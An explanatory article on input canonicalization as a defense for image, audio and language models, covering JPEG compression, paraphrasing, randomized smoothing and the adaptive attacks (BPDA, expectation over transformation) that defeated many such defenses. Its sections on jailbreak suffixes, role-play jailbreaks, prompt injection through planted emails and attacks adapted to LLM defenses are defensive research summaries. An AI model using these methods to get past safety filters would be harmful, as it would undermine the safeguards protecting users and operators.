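# Input canonicalization as a defense for text, image and audio models

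## What is input canonicalization, and what is it meant to stop?

Input canonicalization is a defense for machine-learning models in which a program rewrites each input into a standard form before the model receives it. The rewriting is meant to remove whatever an attacker hid in the details of the input. Because the model doesn't change, an operator can add this step to almost any system, including one the operator did not train and cannot change.

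In an early example with images, *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017) showed a picture of a stop sign that a model classified as a "max speed 100" sign because of pixel changes too small for a person to notice. When they re-saved the altered picture as a JPEG, the common compressed format for photographs, the model classified it as a stop sign again.

For text, the equivalent is to paraphrase the prompt. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested this on harmful requests that ended in a string of gibberish, which a computer search had tuned until the model answered instead of refusing. They had ChatGPT reword each prompt before giving it to the model. On Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model of the time, the share of successful attacks fell from 79% to 5%.

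For sound, a program can resample the recording by lowering the number of measurements per second and then restoring it, which removes the highest frequencies. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) used audio transformations to detect doctored recordings. The system transcribed each recording before and after the transformation and flagged it if the two transcripts differed too much. The reasoning, which also applies to images and text, is that a small further change to a doctored input tends to change the model's output, while the same change to an unaltered input leaves the output mostly the same.

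### A strict definition

An undefended system computes f(x), where f is the model and x is the input. A defended system computes f(t(x)), where t is the transformation.

An input transformation is any change made to an input x before the model reads it. Canonicalization is an input transformation that depends on first specifying which inputs are equivalent. The transformation t must then map all equivalent inputs to the same output, so t(x) = t(z) whenever x and z are equivalent. It must also be idempotent, meaning that applying it again changes nothing, so t(t(x)) = t(x).

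*Robust Learning against Relational Adversaries* (Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2022) gives a clear version of this idea for computer programs. The attacker may rewrite source code in ways that don't change its behavior, for instance by replacing a "for" loop with a "while" loop. Two programs belong to the same equivalence group when such rewrites can turn each into the other. The normalizer picks one fixed member of each group and returns it for every member. It is idempotent because the chosen member belongs to its own group and so maps to itself. The output of f is also invariant, because f receives the same program whichever version the attacker submits. Proofs of robustness rely on this invariance, under conditions that many real defenses do not meet.

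Wang and colleagues warn that a t mapping every input to the same output satisfies both conditions and defeats every attack, but f(t(x)) is then constant, so the system is useless. A good t merges the equivalent inputs and as few others as possible.

*Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests defenses for models that control robots from camera images and a typed command. One of them, "nearest-task canonicalization", replaces whatever the user typed with the closest entry on a fixed list of approved commands. This is canonicalization in nearly the full sense, since an approved command maps to itself and every variant of it should map to it too. But the defense is not far from worthless, because the robot can no longer follow any instruction that is not on the list.

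### The origin in software security

Canonicalization is older than its use in machine learning. Programs constantly have to check names and addresses, and there are often several ways to write the same one. In a file path, for example, two dots mean "go up one folder", so a single file can have any number of paths.

MITRE's *CWE-180*, an entry in a public catalog of software weaknesses, describes a program that should open only files inside a folder called safe_dir. The program checks that the path begins with "/safe_dir/" and only afterwards works out where the path leads. If an attacker submits "/safe_dir/../", the path passes the check but resolves to "/", the top of the file system. The fix is to resolve the path to its canonical form first, then check and use that form. SEI's *FIO16-J. Canonicalize path names before validating them*, a coding rule from the Software Engineering Institute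 at Carnegie Mellon University, requires the same order and also covers links and shortcuts, whose names may not show where they point. According to Wang and colleagues, network security adopted normalization in the early 2000s for systems that monitor traffic for intruders.

MITRE also warns programmers not to decode the same input twice, because decoding is not idempotent. A character that an attacker encoded twice still looks harmless when the program checks it after the first decoding, and becomes dangerous after the second.

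The operating system defines exactly which file paths lead to the same file, but nobody has defined which pixel grids are the same photograph or which sentences make the same request. Designers can therefore only approximate a canonical form for photographs and prompts.

### Four kinds of transformation

Set against the strict definition, the usual methods fall out as follows.

| Kind | Examples | One output for all equivalent inputs? | Idempotent? |
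|---|---|---|---|
| Exact normalization | Unicode normalization | Yes, for the equivalences in the standard | Yes |
| Lossy compression | JPEG, resizing, audio quantization | Only for some near neighbors | Nearly (JPEG); yes (resizing to a fixed size, rounding to a fixed scale) |
| Rewriting by a model | Paraphrase, purification | No | No |
| Random transformation | Random retokenization, random cropping | No, one input has many outputs | No |

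Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, allows some characters to be coded in more than one way. For example, an accented letter can be a single code, or the code for the plain letter followed by one for the accent. SEI's *IDS01-J. Normalize strings before validating them* tells programmers to convert such text to a normal form before validating it, because equivalent strings then have "a unique binary representation". This is real canonicalization, but only for the equivalences that Unicode lists.

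A JPEG encoder separates brightness from color and reduces the color detail, to which the eye is less sensitive. It then converts small blocks of the picture into frequencies and rounds the results, most coarsely where the detail is finest. Das and colleagues reasoned that because an attacker's noise is invisible to people and JPEG discards what people do not notice, JPEG should discard the noise. It often does, but rounding does not merge all inputs that lie close together. Rounded to the nearest ten, 11 and 14 both become 10, but 14 and 16 become 10 and 20. Rounding therefore removes some small differences and enlarges others, which an informed attacker can try to exploit. Audio quantization, which rounds each measurement of a sound wave to a coarser scale, has the same weakness. SEI's glossary for programmers uses "canonicalization" only for reduction to an equivalent form and has a separate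 term for a "lossy conversion", which is how it would classify JPEG.

Paraphrasing and purification use a generative model to recreate the input. Purification rebuilds an image or recording, ideally without the noise an attacker added, and Jain and colleagues present paraphrasing as the text counterpart of older image defenses of this type. The output usually varies by chance. Jain and colleagues ran ChatGPT at a temperature of 0.7, which makes word choice partly random, so the same prompt could be paraphrased differently on each run, and paraphrasing the result would change the text again. ChatGPT occasionally answered a harmless prompt instead of rewording it, and the target model received the answer as its instruction.

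Random retokenization does the opposite of canonicalization. A language model reads tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. The most common splitting method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes and joins neighbors in a fixed order learned beforehand, so the same text always gives the same tokens. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) calls this default sequence the canonical tokenization and every other valid split of the text non-canonical. An attacker who can send only text therefore produces canonical tokens even without a defense. Jain and colleagues' defense deliberately produced non-canonical tokens by skipping a random share of the joins, so "studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing".

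Retokenization was proposed on the suspicion that a gibberish suffix depends on an exact combination of tokens and would fail if split differently. Ordinary text suffers less, at least on good models. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 20 benchmarks with randomly split input. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4% of its normal performance and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct kept 73.1%. Retokenization may therefore be a workable defense, but it turns one standard form into many, and the number of possible splits grows exponentially with the length of the text.

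### Attacks on detail and attacks through meaning

Three types of attack matter here. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get around the restrictions on a model's output. Prompt injection exploits the practice of putting untrusted text in the same prompt as trusted instructions. Developers of assistants and agents worry most about someone planting commands in an email or web page that the model will read while working for somebody else. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between the two text attacks, jailbreaks, in which the user works against the model's designer, and prompt injections, in which an outsider works against the user.

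These types overlap (a tuned suffix that jailbreaks a chatbot is also an adversarial example), and an attack's type doesn't predict very well whether canonicalization will help. The part of the input that makes the attack work is a better predictor.

Pixel noise and its audio equivalent depend on exact numerical values. Gibberish suffixes depend on an exact run of tokens. The search that produced the suffixes in Jain and colleagues' tests adjusted 20 tokens over 500 steps. Such suffixes mean nothing to a human reader, so a paraphraser tends to drop them.

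Other attacks are written in plain language. NIST lists role-play, in which the user assigns the model a persona with no scruples, and direct orders not to refuse. A planted email may contain a request to forward some files, and a faithful paraphrase would keep that request. The more faithfully t preserves meaning, the more reliably it preserves this kind of attack. A bare request can also be enough. Alpaca-7B, another model in Jain and colleagues' tests, complied with 95% of harmful requests that had no suffix. Adding the suffix raised the figure to 96%, and paraphrasing lowered it only to 88%.

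Disguised text lies between these extremes. An attacker may encipher a forbidden word, swap its letters for symbols or break it into pieces, and a normalizer that recognizes the disguise can undo it. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) studied a 2024 competition in which contestants tried to get past layers of instructions and filters around a language model. Maloyan sorted the successful attacks into four classes: requests posed as code, text in character codes, split words and contextual misdirection. As countermeasures, Maloyan names input normalization and isolating system instructions from the rest of the context. Normalization suits character codes and split words because they change only how the text is written, but it has nothing to undo in contextual misdirection, which relies on the text's meaning.

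Automated attacks no longer have to look like gibberish. Nasr and colleagues used language models to propose and refine attack texts, and the examples they print are in fluent English. One presents the malicious task as a formality to complete before the user's request can go ahead, and paraphrasing it would change little that the attack depends on.

### Measuring a defense

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its stated goal. Studies count different kinds of attempts. Das and colleagues used pictures that the classifier had labeled correctly before the attack, while Jain and colleagues used harmful requests. The rate also needs to be compared with a baseline. Vicuna's 5% rate after paraphrasing equals its rate on the same kind of request without a suffix, so paraphrasing removed the suffix's entire measured effect.

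Results also depend on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the model's parameters. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, and gray-box covers the range between. Researchers disagree about which level a defense should withstand. Jain and colleagues treated white-box robustness as an aspiration and argued for gray-box tests, since companies keep their parameters secret and anyone who has a model's parameters can train the refusals away without using attack strings. Nasr and colleagues follow the older computer security rule of assuming that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power. This stricter assumption is often realistic for canonicalization because anyone can run JPEG compression or Unicode normalization themselves, although a paraphrasing model with a private prompt is harder to copy.

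An attacker who knows about the defense can design inputs to get past it. In a non-adaptive test, the attacker looks for an input that fools f alone, and the tester then feeds that input to f(t(x)), the system actually running. In an adaptive test, the attacker looks for an input that fools f(t(x)) as a whole. NIST classes adaptive attacks as white-box, but an attacker can also adapt without knowing the parameters, by sending prompts through the defense and keeping the ones that work.

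Attacks adapted to a defense can succeed far more often than attacks built for an undefended model. Nasr and colleagues adapted attacks to each of 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Success rose above 90% for most of them. The defenses ranged from special prompts to retrained models, so the result doesn't directly measure how well JPEG compression or paraphrasing works. But a low success rate for attacks built for an undefended model is very weak evidence that a transformation will stop an attacker who knows it is there.

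## When can transforming an input guarantee robustness?

A guarantee requires an exact statement of what the attacker may do. For program code, Wang and colleagues could list the allowed rewrites, and they used such lists to build a defense called "normalize-and-predict". It normalizes the training data as well as each new input.

### A proof for known moves

A move is any edit the attacker can make. For the guarantee to hold, the defender must know every move, each move must be reversible, and the transformation t must return the same representative for all inputs that moves can turn into each other.

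Suppose the attacker starts with x and reaches z after any number of moves. The reverse moves lead from z back to x, so the two belong to the same equivalence class. Therefore t(x) = t(z), and f(t(x)) = f(t(z)).

The proof assumes nothing about f, so it holds for a neural network of any size and against a white-box attacker with unlimited computing power, since every candidate the attacker could try gives the same output. But it guarantees only that the output stays the same, so if the model mislabels the representative, it mislabels every version of the input.

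Wang and colleagues applied this to a malware detector that represents each program as a list of the API calls it makes (requests to ready-made functions of the operating system or a library). A malware author can often swap one call for another that does the same job. Wang and colleagues identified nearly 2,000 groups of interchangeable calls and merged each group with a logical "or", so the detector's input shows only whether the program uses any call in the group. The normalization is exact for swaps within these groups, and the proof applies to them.

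A malware author can also add calls that the program does not need. The attacker's list has no change that reverses an addition, so additions fail the second condition. Forcing t to ignore additions would make it return the same output for every program, because a program with no calls can become any other program through additions alone. For additions, the researchers instead used adversarial training (training the model on attacked examples), which often improves robustness but does not guarantee it.

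The attack raised the share of malware that the undefended detector missed from 6.2% to 100%. With adversarial training alone, the share rose from 5.8% to 27.9%. With both adversarial training and normalization, it rose only from 5.0% to 5.5%.

Their other test used a t that was only approximately right. The task was to identify which of 204 programmers wrote a piece of C++ code, while an attacker disguised the author's style with edits that didn't change what the code did. Finding an exact canonical form can be computationally very hard, so their normalizer instead counts certain features of the code, such as "for" loops, and keeps applying edits that lower the count until no edit lowers it further. Two equivalent programs can end up in different forms, and then the proof doesn't apply to them.

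| Accuracy of the neural network | No defense | Adversarial training | Normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.4% | 76.7% | 78.7% |
| Attack with the 35 edits the normalizer handles | 21.1% | 30.8% | 71.2% |
| Attack with all 42 edits | 0.9% | 25.2% | 49.9% |

The first two figures in the last column would be equal if normalization were exact, and the 7.5-point gap between them comes from the shortcut. The further drop to 49.9% comes from seven edits that the normalizer does not handle, so the first condition fails. Even so, normalization did far better than adversarial training, and it added less than 12 hours of computing, while adversarial training took more than 20 days.

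### What normalization gives up

Merging two inputs removes the differences between them, which the model may have needed. In an example from Wang and colleagues, malware authors mostly call an open-source version of some function and avoid a secured version that does the same thing. Which version a program calls is then good evidence of whether it is malware, but a detector that merges the two calls can't use that evidence.

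Wang and colleagues argue that this evidence was never safe to rely on, because a capable attacker would switch to the secured version. They prove that exact normalization does not lower the best robust accuracy that any classifier could reach. Robust accuracy is the share of all inputs that a model labels correctly and would still label correctly after any sequence of moves. If a classifier gives different labels to two inputs with the same normalized form, an attacker who can reach one can also reach the other, so the classifier already fails on every input from which either is reachable. Making it give both the same label therefore does not reduce its robust accuracy.

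The guarantee does not cover accuracy on ordinary inputs. In the authorship test, normalization lowered that accuracy by 9.7 points and raised accuracy under the 35-edit attack by 50.1 points. If all errors count equally, it reduces errors overall when more than about one file in six comes from an attacker, and increases them when attacks are rarer.

This drawback is also why Wang and colleagues left some edits out of the normalizer. They did not normalize variable and function names because that could hide who wrote the code. They also did not move a function's code into the places that call it, since other files might depend on that function.

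Merging inputs from different classes is even worse, and attackers can sometimes exploit it. For example, resizing can reduce two visibly different pictures to the same small one.

### Why random noise gives no guarantee by itself

Images do not fit this scheme. Researchers usually assume that an attacker can change the pixels by up to a small amount, called the perturbation budget. Each such change can be reversed, but a long enough chain of them can turn any image into any other. If t gave the same output for every two images within the budget of each other, it would give the same output for all images. Any useful t must therefore have boundaries where its output changes, and some images will lie close to one.

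Some defenses make t random instead, for example by adding noise or rotating the picture by a random angle, in the hope that an attacker can't prepare for a change that varies each time. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) identified a basic problem with this in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*. A random t usually makes the model less accurate, so developers retrain the model on transformed inputs until it is accurate on them, which makes it invariant to t. But if f(t(x)) = f(x) for every input, including attacked ones, the system gives the same wrong answers as it would without t.

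In their worked example, each input is a single number x. The two classes are equally common, and their inputs follow normal distributions with variance 1, one centered on +1 and the other on −1. The undefended model classifies x by its sign. It is right with probability Φ(1) = 84.1%, where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a.

If an attacker can shift x by up to 0.5 toward the wrong side, an input from the positive class stays correctly classified only if x is above 0.5. The other class is symmetric, so the model is both correct and robust on Φ(0.5) = 69.1% of inputs. Dividing this by the 84.1% accuracy without an attack gives 82.2%, the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under attack. Gao and colleagues call this ratio robust accuracy, but Wang and colleagues use that term for the 69.1%.

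The defense adds a random number θ with mean 1 and variance 1. The sum x + θ has variance 2 and is centered on 2 for the positive class and on 0 for the negative class. The model still classifies by the sign of its input, so it now misclassifies half of the negative class. Its accuracy is ½[Φ(0) + Φ(2/√2)] = 71.1%, and it is correct and robust on ½[Φ(−0.5/√2) + Φ(1.5/√2)] = 60.9% of inputs.

Retraining moves the boundary from 0 to 1, halfway between the new centers. Accuracy becomes Φ(1/√2), and the share of inputs classified both correctly and robustly becomes Φ(0.5/√2). Finally, the system can draw θ many times and take a majority vote. The noise then cancels out, and the vote depends only on the sign of x, as the decision did at the start.

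| System | Correct | Correct and robust | Robust among correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise added | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise added, model retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Noise added, model retrained, majority vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Adding noise lowers the share of all inputs that are both correct and robust from 69.1% to 60.9%, even though the figure in the last column rises from 82.2% to 85.7%. The attack overturns fewer correct answers, 10.2% of inputs compared with 15.0%, but the noise alone makes another 13% incorrect. In this example the defense reduces accuracy both with and without an attack, and each step that restores accuracy also removes some of the apparent robustness.

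Gao and colleagues prove that this always happens in their setting. They measure invariance as the probability that the defended and undefended models agree. Invariance rises and the ratio in the last column strictly falls as retraining moves the boundary toward its best position and voting then removes the noise.

The proof in the appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* uses a budget of 1 instead of 0.5. At that budget, the share of inputs classified both correctly and robustly is exactly 50%, regardless of where the boundary lies or how strong the noise is. Robustness appears to increase only because the same 50% is divided by a lower accuracy.

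The theorem covers only this one-dimensional problem with normally distributed noise. Gao and colleagues saw the same decline in experiments with image classifiers and also broke several published randomized defenses.

The invariance that normalize-and-predict aims for is different from the invariance that causes the problem here. Wang and colleagues want the whole system's output to stay the same when the attacker makes a move, while Gao and colleagues warn against a model whose output stays the same when the defender applies t. A good t should change the model's answers on attacked inputs but not on ordinary ones. Exact normalization does this by sending the attacked input back to a standard form. Adding noise doesn't restore a standard form, and a model that learns to ignore the noise on ordinary inputs may learn to ignore it on attacked inputs too.

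### Randomized smoothing

Noise can still support a guarantee if the system classifies many noisy copies of the input, takes a vote, and measures how decisive the vote is. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the standard result. Its smoothed classifier g(x) returns the class that the base classifier f is most likely to choose when normal noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel of x.

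Suppose f chooses class A with probability p, where p is more than one half. Then g returns A for every input within a distance

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

of x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Distance here is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.5, a vote of 90% certifies a radius of 0.64, and a vote of 99% certifies 1.16.

The proof is based on the worst possible f. Suppose an attack shifts x by a distance d. The noisy copies of x and of the shifted input form two overlapping clouds. Among all classifiers that label a share p of the first cloud as A, the one that labels the least of the second cloud as A has a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. Even this classifier labels a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ) of the second cloud as A, which is above one half when d is less than R. Knowing only p, we can't guarantee a larger radius, because for some f with that p,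 the most common label among the noisy copies changes just beyond R.

In Gao and colleagues' example, with the noise centered on zero, the formula gives R = |x|, the true distance to the boundary. It therefore certifies 69.1% of inputs as correct at a radius of 0.5, the same share that was robust without voting. Voting doesn't make the classifier in this example more robust, but it does prove how robust the classifier already is. Neural networks have boundaries that are not flat, so voting does change those boundaries, and Cohen and colleagues found that smoothing made their image classifiers much more robust than an undefended network of the same design.

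Smoothing also needs f to be invariant to noise, a property that undermines other random defenses. The more reliably f ignores the noise, the higher p is and the larger the certified radius, so Cohen and colleagues trained f on noisy pictures. A newer method first runs each noisy copy through a denoiser, much as in purification. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) used this method as a baseline and added a second smoothed model that chooses the noise level for each picture.

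The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, a standard photo collection with 1,000 classes. Certified accuracy is the share of test photos that a system labels correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one shown.

| Radius | 2019, best noise level | Denoiser, σ = 0.5 | Denoiser, σ = 1.0 | Noise level chosen per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 64.4% | 47.8% | 60.6% |
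| 1.0 | 37% | 52.4% | 37.4% | 48.0% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 0% | 24.0% | 17.0% |

Denoising was a large improvement. Choosing the noise level for each image gives one system that works at every radius in the table, but at each radius one of the fixed levels does better.

The 0% results from sampling. Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the system estimates a lower bound from a limited number of noisy copies. With the 10,000 copies that Sun and colleagues used, the certified radius is at most about 3.2σ, or 1.6 when σ is 0.5, even if every copy gets the same label. Certification is also slow. In 2019 it took 100,000 copies and 110 seconds per ImageNet picture. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a nearly tenfold speedup from calculating how the noise passes through a linear approximation of the model, so its certificates presumably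 depend on how good that approximation is.

These certificates cover only small total changes to an image's pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.0 covers changing one pixel from black to white, or 1,000 pixels by 8/255 each. A sticker on a road sign or a slight rotation can change the pixels far more than that. Researchers have developed versions of smoothing for some rotations and for other measures of distance, but each needs its own certificate.

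The certificate also applies to an ideal vote over infinitely many copies. A real system samples a limited number of copies and abstains when the vote is too close. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier abstained on 12% of ordinary pictures, and they note that an attacker inside the certified radius could make it abstain much more often. Within these limits the guarantee holds and, like that of normalize-and-predict, doesn't depend on what the attacker knows.

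### Smoothing for language and vision-language models

SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues proposed in 2023, applies the idea to jailbreaks. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes a random share of the characters in each, and runs them all through the model. If most of the answers are refusals or otherwise harmless, it returns one of those.

SmoothLLM's original certificate assumes that a jailbreak suffix always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) tested this assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna, both with 7 billion parameters, and found that it rarely holds. The attack success rate fell gradually as more characters changed but did not reach zero. In one fitted curve for Llama 2, it levels off at about 4.3%.

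They replaced the assumption with a weaker one, that a suffix with at least k changed characters works with probability at most ε. For one type of attack on Llama 2, they estimated that ε falls to 5% when six characters are changed. They calculated that about ten copies of the prompt are then typically enough for the defense to succeed at least 95% of the time.

This guarantee is much weaker than the one for images. Cohen and colleagues assume nothing about the model or how the attacker finds the shift. Kumarappan and Mehrotra have to measure how fragile existing attacks are and assume that the next attack will be just as fragile. They also assume that the attacker does not adapt the suffix to the defense. The certificate would not cover a jailbreak written to survive typing errors, and a fluent request in plain language may survive them without any special effort.

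A vision-language model takes pictures as well as text, so the original theorem can cover its picture input. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds noise to the picture, leaves the text unchanged, and uses another language model to judge each answer as harmful or harmless. The vote is then between two classes, and the formula for R applies. In tests on LLaVA 1.6, an open model, the method certified refusals for many harmful requests with attacked pictures, but not for a request that the model mostly answered anyway.

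Seferis and colleagues prove that the certificate holds despite mistakes by the judge, as long as the judge's error rate is below one half. Their proof assumes that the judge is as likely to mistake harmful answers for harmless ones as the reverse. A judge that erred mainly toward "harmless" would inflate the vote for that label, so the certified radius could be too large.

### Why "same meaning" has no known canonical form

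Neither route to a guarantee carries over easily to the wording of a prompt. Smoothing needs a suitable kind of noise, and Seferis and colleagues say that text has no direct analogue to the Gaussian noise used for images. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that this is because tokens come from a fixed list, so a number such as 0.3 cannot be added to a token.

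Normalize-and-predict would need to sort all prompts into classes whose members mean the same thing, and there are good reasons to doubt that anyone can specify such classes for everyday language.

An equivalence relation must be transitive, so if a means the same as b, and b the same as c, then a must mean the same as c. Close paraphrase isn't transitive. "Delete the old backups" is close to "clear out the old backups", which is close to "clear out the old files", which is close to "tidy up the old files". Most people would accept each step, but someone following the last instruction need not delete any backups. As with pixels, a t that merged every pair of close paraphrases would also merge unrelated requests.

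Ambiguity causes the same problem in fewer steps. "I saw her duck" can mean "I saw the duck she owns" or "I saw her bend down". If the ambiguous sentence is equivalent to both, transitivity makes those two equivalent to each other. A designer could use context to separate the readings, but then t has to interpret the text correctly before normalizing it, and an attacker can try to make t misinterpret it.

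Which differences matter also depends on the task. A content filter can usually treat a rude and a polite version of a request as the same, while a system that edits letters for tone can't. Wang and colleagues could check each edit to a program against one standard, that the code must behave the same when it runs, but there is no such test for edits to a sentence.

Using a language model to judge which texts mean the same doesn't supply the missing relation. Seferis and colleagues use one to group answers, comparing each new answer with earlier ones and adding it to a group that the model judges equivalent. If these judgments aren't transitive, the groups can depend on the order in which the answers arrive. This may be good enough for counting votes, but the proof for normalize-and-predict needs t(x) = t(z) for every equivalent pair, including pairs an attacker has chosen because the model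 misjudges them.

Narrower equivalence relations exist for text, such as the one between character sequences that Unicode lists as equivalent. The proof covers every variation on such a list, but not rewordings outside it.

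## How do attackers adapt to a transformation they know about?

Most transformations come without a proof that they work, so researchers judge them by trying to break them. For images, the usual tool is the gradient, which measures how much the model's error would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter. An attacker with a copy of the model can compute the gradient exactly and then shift every pixel in the direction that increases the error.

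An attacker who knows about the transformation t takes the gradient of the whole system f(t(x)) and repeats this step many times:

x ← x + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(t(x)), y))

Here y is the correct label, L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's output is, and α is the step size. After each step, the attacker pulls the image back inside the perturbation budget. This method is called projected gradient descent and is one of the most established attacks.

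By the chain rule, the gradient of the whole system is

∇ₓ L(f(t(x)), y) = J(x)ᵀ · ∇_z L(f(z), y), evaluated at z = t(x),

where J(x) is a table of slopes that gives how much each output pixel of t changes when each input pixel changes. Resizing, for instance, amounts to multiplying the image by a fixed matrix M, so J is simply M. A smooth t is therefore just one more layer to differentiate, and it does little to slow the attacker down.

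### Backward-pass approximation

Rounding breaks attacks that follow the gradient. If a transformation rounds to the nearest ten, 13 and 13.1 both become 10, so the slope there is zero. At 15, where the output jumps from 10 to 20, the slope is undefined. The gradient of the whole system is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the attacker can't use it to decide how to change the input. JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction, which stores each pixel with fewer brightness levels, both involve rounding.

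In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017), Guo, Rana and colleagues wrote that the transformation should ideally be "complex, non-differentiable, and potentially stochastic", because that makes the system hard to attack even for someone who knows both the model and the transformation.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found a way around the missing slope. A program computes a gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the input through t and f to get the output, and the backward pass works back from the error to the pixels. Their method, backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), keeps the real t on the forward pass and swaps in a smooth stand-in on the backward pass. Many defenses change the picture only slightly, so t(x) ≈ x, and the simplest stand-in is a function that does nothing:

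∇ₓ f(t(x)) ≈ ∇_z f(z), evaluated at z = t(x).

Suppose a pixel has the value 13, t rounds it to 10, and the model would make a mistake if it received 20. The true gradient is zero. With BPDA, the attacker calculates how the model would respond to a value slightly above 10, finds that a higher value moves it toward the mistake, and raises the pixel to 14 and then 15. At 15, the real t returns 20 and the attack succeeds.

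The forward pass has to use the real t. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in for both passes, the attack either failed completely or worked far less well, because it targeted a different system from the one being defended. BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack because each step is slightly wrong, but the errors mostly cancel out.

If t changes its input a lot, the attacker needs a better stand-in for it on the backward pass. One defense, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a pixel value of 0.66 became 1111110000. Its developers tested it with an attack designed for such codes, and the model was still 50% accurate. Athalye and colleagues replaced each sudden jump from 0 to 1 with a gradual ramp on the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 0% under the same limit on pixel changes.

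The developers also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. The new attack cut this to 30%, while adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50%. The encoding had made the model less robust, apparently because the developers had trained it against an attack that was too weak.

### Expectation over transformation

A random t causes a different problem because the gradient depends on the draw, and a change that fools the model after one draw may do nothing after the next. Researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how the system draws t but cannot see in advance the draw for a particular input.

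The standard answer is expectation over transformation (EOT). It came from research on physical objects, which a camera may see from any angle and in any light. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, wanted one altered object that would fool a classifier in nearly every photograph. So they looked for the change that works best on average over many random views. With θ standing for the random draw, the attacker follows the average gradient

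E[∇ₓ L(f(t_θ(x)), y)] ≈ (1/m) · Σⱼ ∇ₓ L(f(t_θⱼ(x)), y),

where the sum covers m fresh draws at each step. They 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern computed this way, and the classifier labeled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

EOT also works with BPDA. If t is both random and non-differentiable, the attacker averages approximate gradients.

Randomizing the transformation generally forces the attacker to make a larger change, because the change has to survive a wider range of transformations. In principle, a defender could randomize so much that any successful change would be plainly visible, but the model also has to work on ordinary pictures transformed in the same way.

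### The image defenses of 2018

Two input transformations presented at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, became the standard test cases. Guo and colleagues tried five: cropping and rescaling, bit-depth reduction, JPEG compression, and two more elaborate methods, total variance minimization and image quilting. Total variance minimization keeps a random selection of pixels and fills in the rest with the smoothest picture that fits them. Image quilting rebuilds the picture from a library of a million small patches cut from clean photographs, so no pixel the attacker touched remains. Guo and colleagues reported that their best defense stopped 60% of strong gray-box attacks and 90% of black-box attacks. Their gray-box attacker had the model's parameters but didn't know there was a defense.

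The other, simpler defense, from *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), resized each picture to a random size and placed it at a random position inside a black border, which gave 12,528 possible patterns. Two strong attacks designed without the defense in mind reduced an unprotected classifier, Inception-v3, to 0% accuracy on pictures it had labeled correctly. With the defense in place, it scored 98.3% and 96.9% on the same attacked pictures. Combined with an adversarially trained model, the method came second among 107 teams in a 2017 defense competition.

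Xie and colleagues considered attackers who knew about the random step. They let the attacker prepare against a fixed set of patterns, which brought accuracy down to 32.8%. They called an attack on all 12,528 patterns at once "computationally impossible", but an attacker who draws a few dozen new patterns at every step soon finds a change that works on nearly all of them. Preparing against a fixed set is weaker because the change becomes fitted to those particular patterns.

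Athalye and colleagues attacked both defenses and several others from the same conference.

| Defense | Accuracy its developers reported under attack | Accuracy under the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues' strongest transformations | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (purification with a generative model) | 46% | 9% |

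The rows are not comparable because the defenses used different images and budgets. For random resizing, the attack counted as a success only if the classifier was wrong all ten times out of ten. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses, seven of which depended on missing or misleading gradients. They broke six of these seven completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training, and their results held up, with the better one keeping 47% accuracy.

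Much of this effort later proved unnecessary. Gao and colleagues took five randomized defenses that others had broken with EOT and attacked them again using a single random draw per step. The attacks still succeeded between 96.1% and 100% of the time. The attack on random resizing succeeded every time with 200 gradient computations, compared with 30,000 in the original attack. The attack on Guo and colleagues' defense used 1,000 instead of 30,000 and succeeded 99.0% of the time. For another of the five, both the old and new attacks used 4,000.

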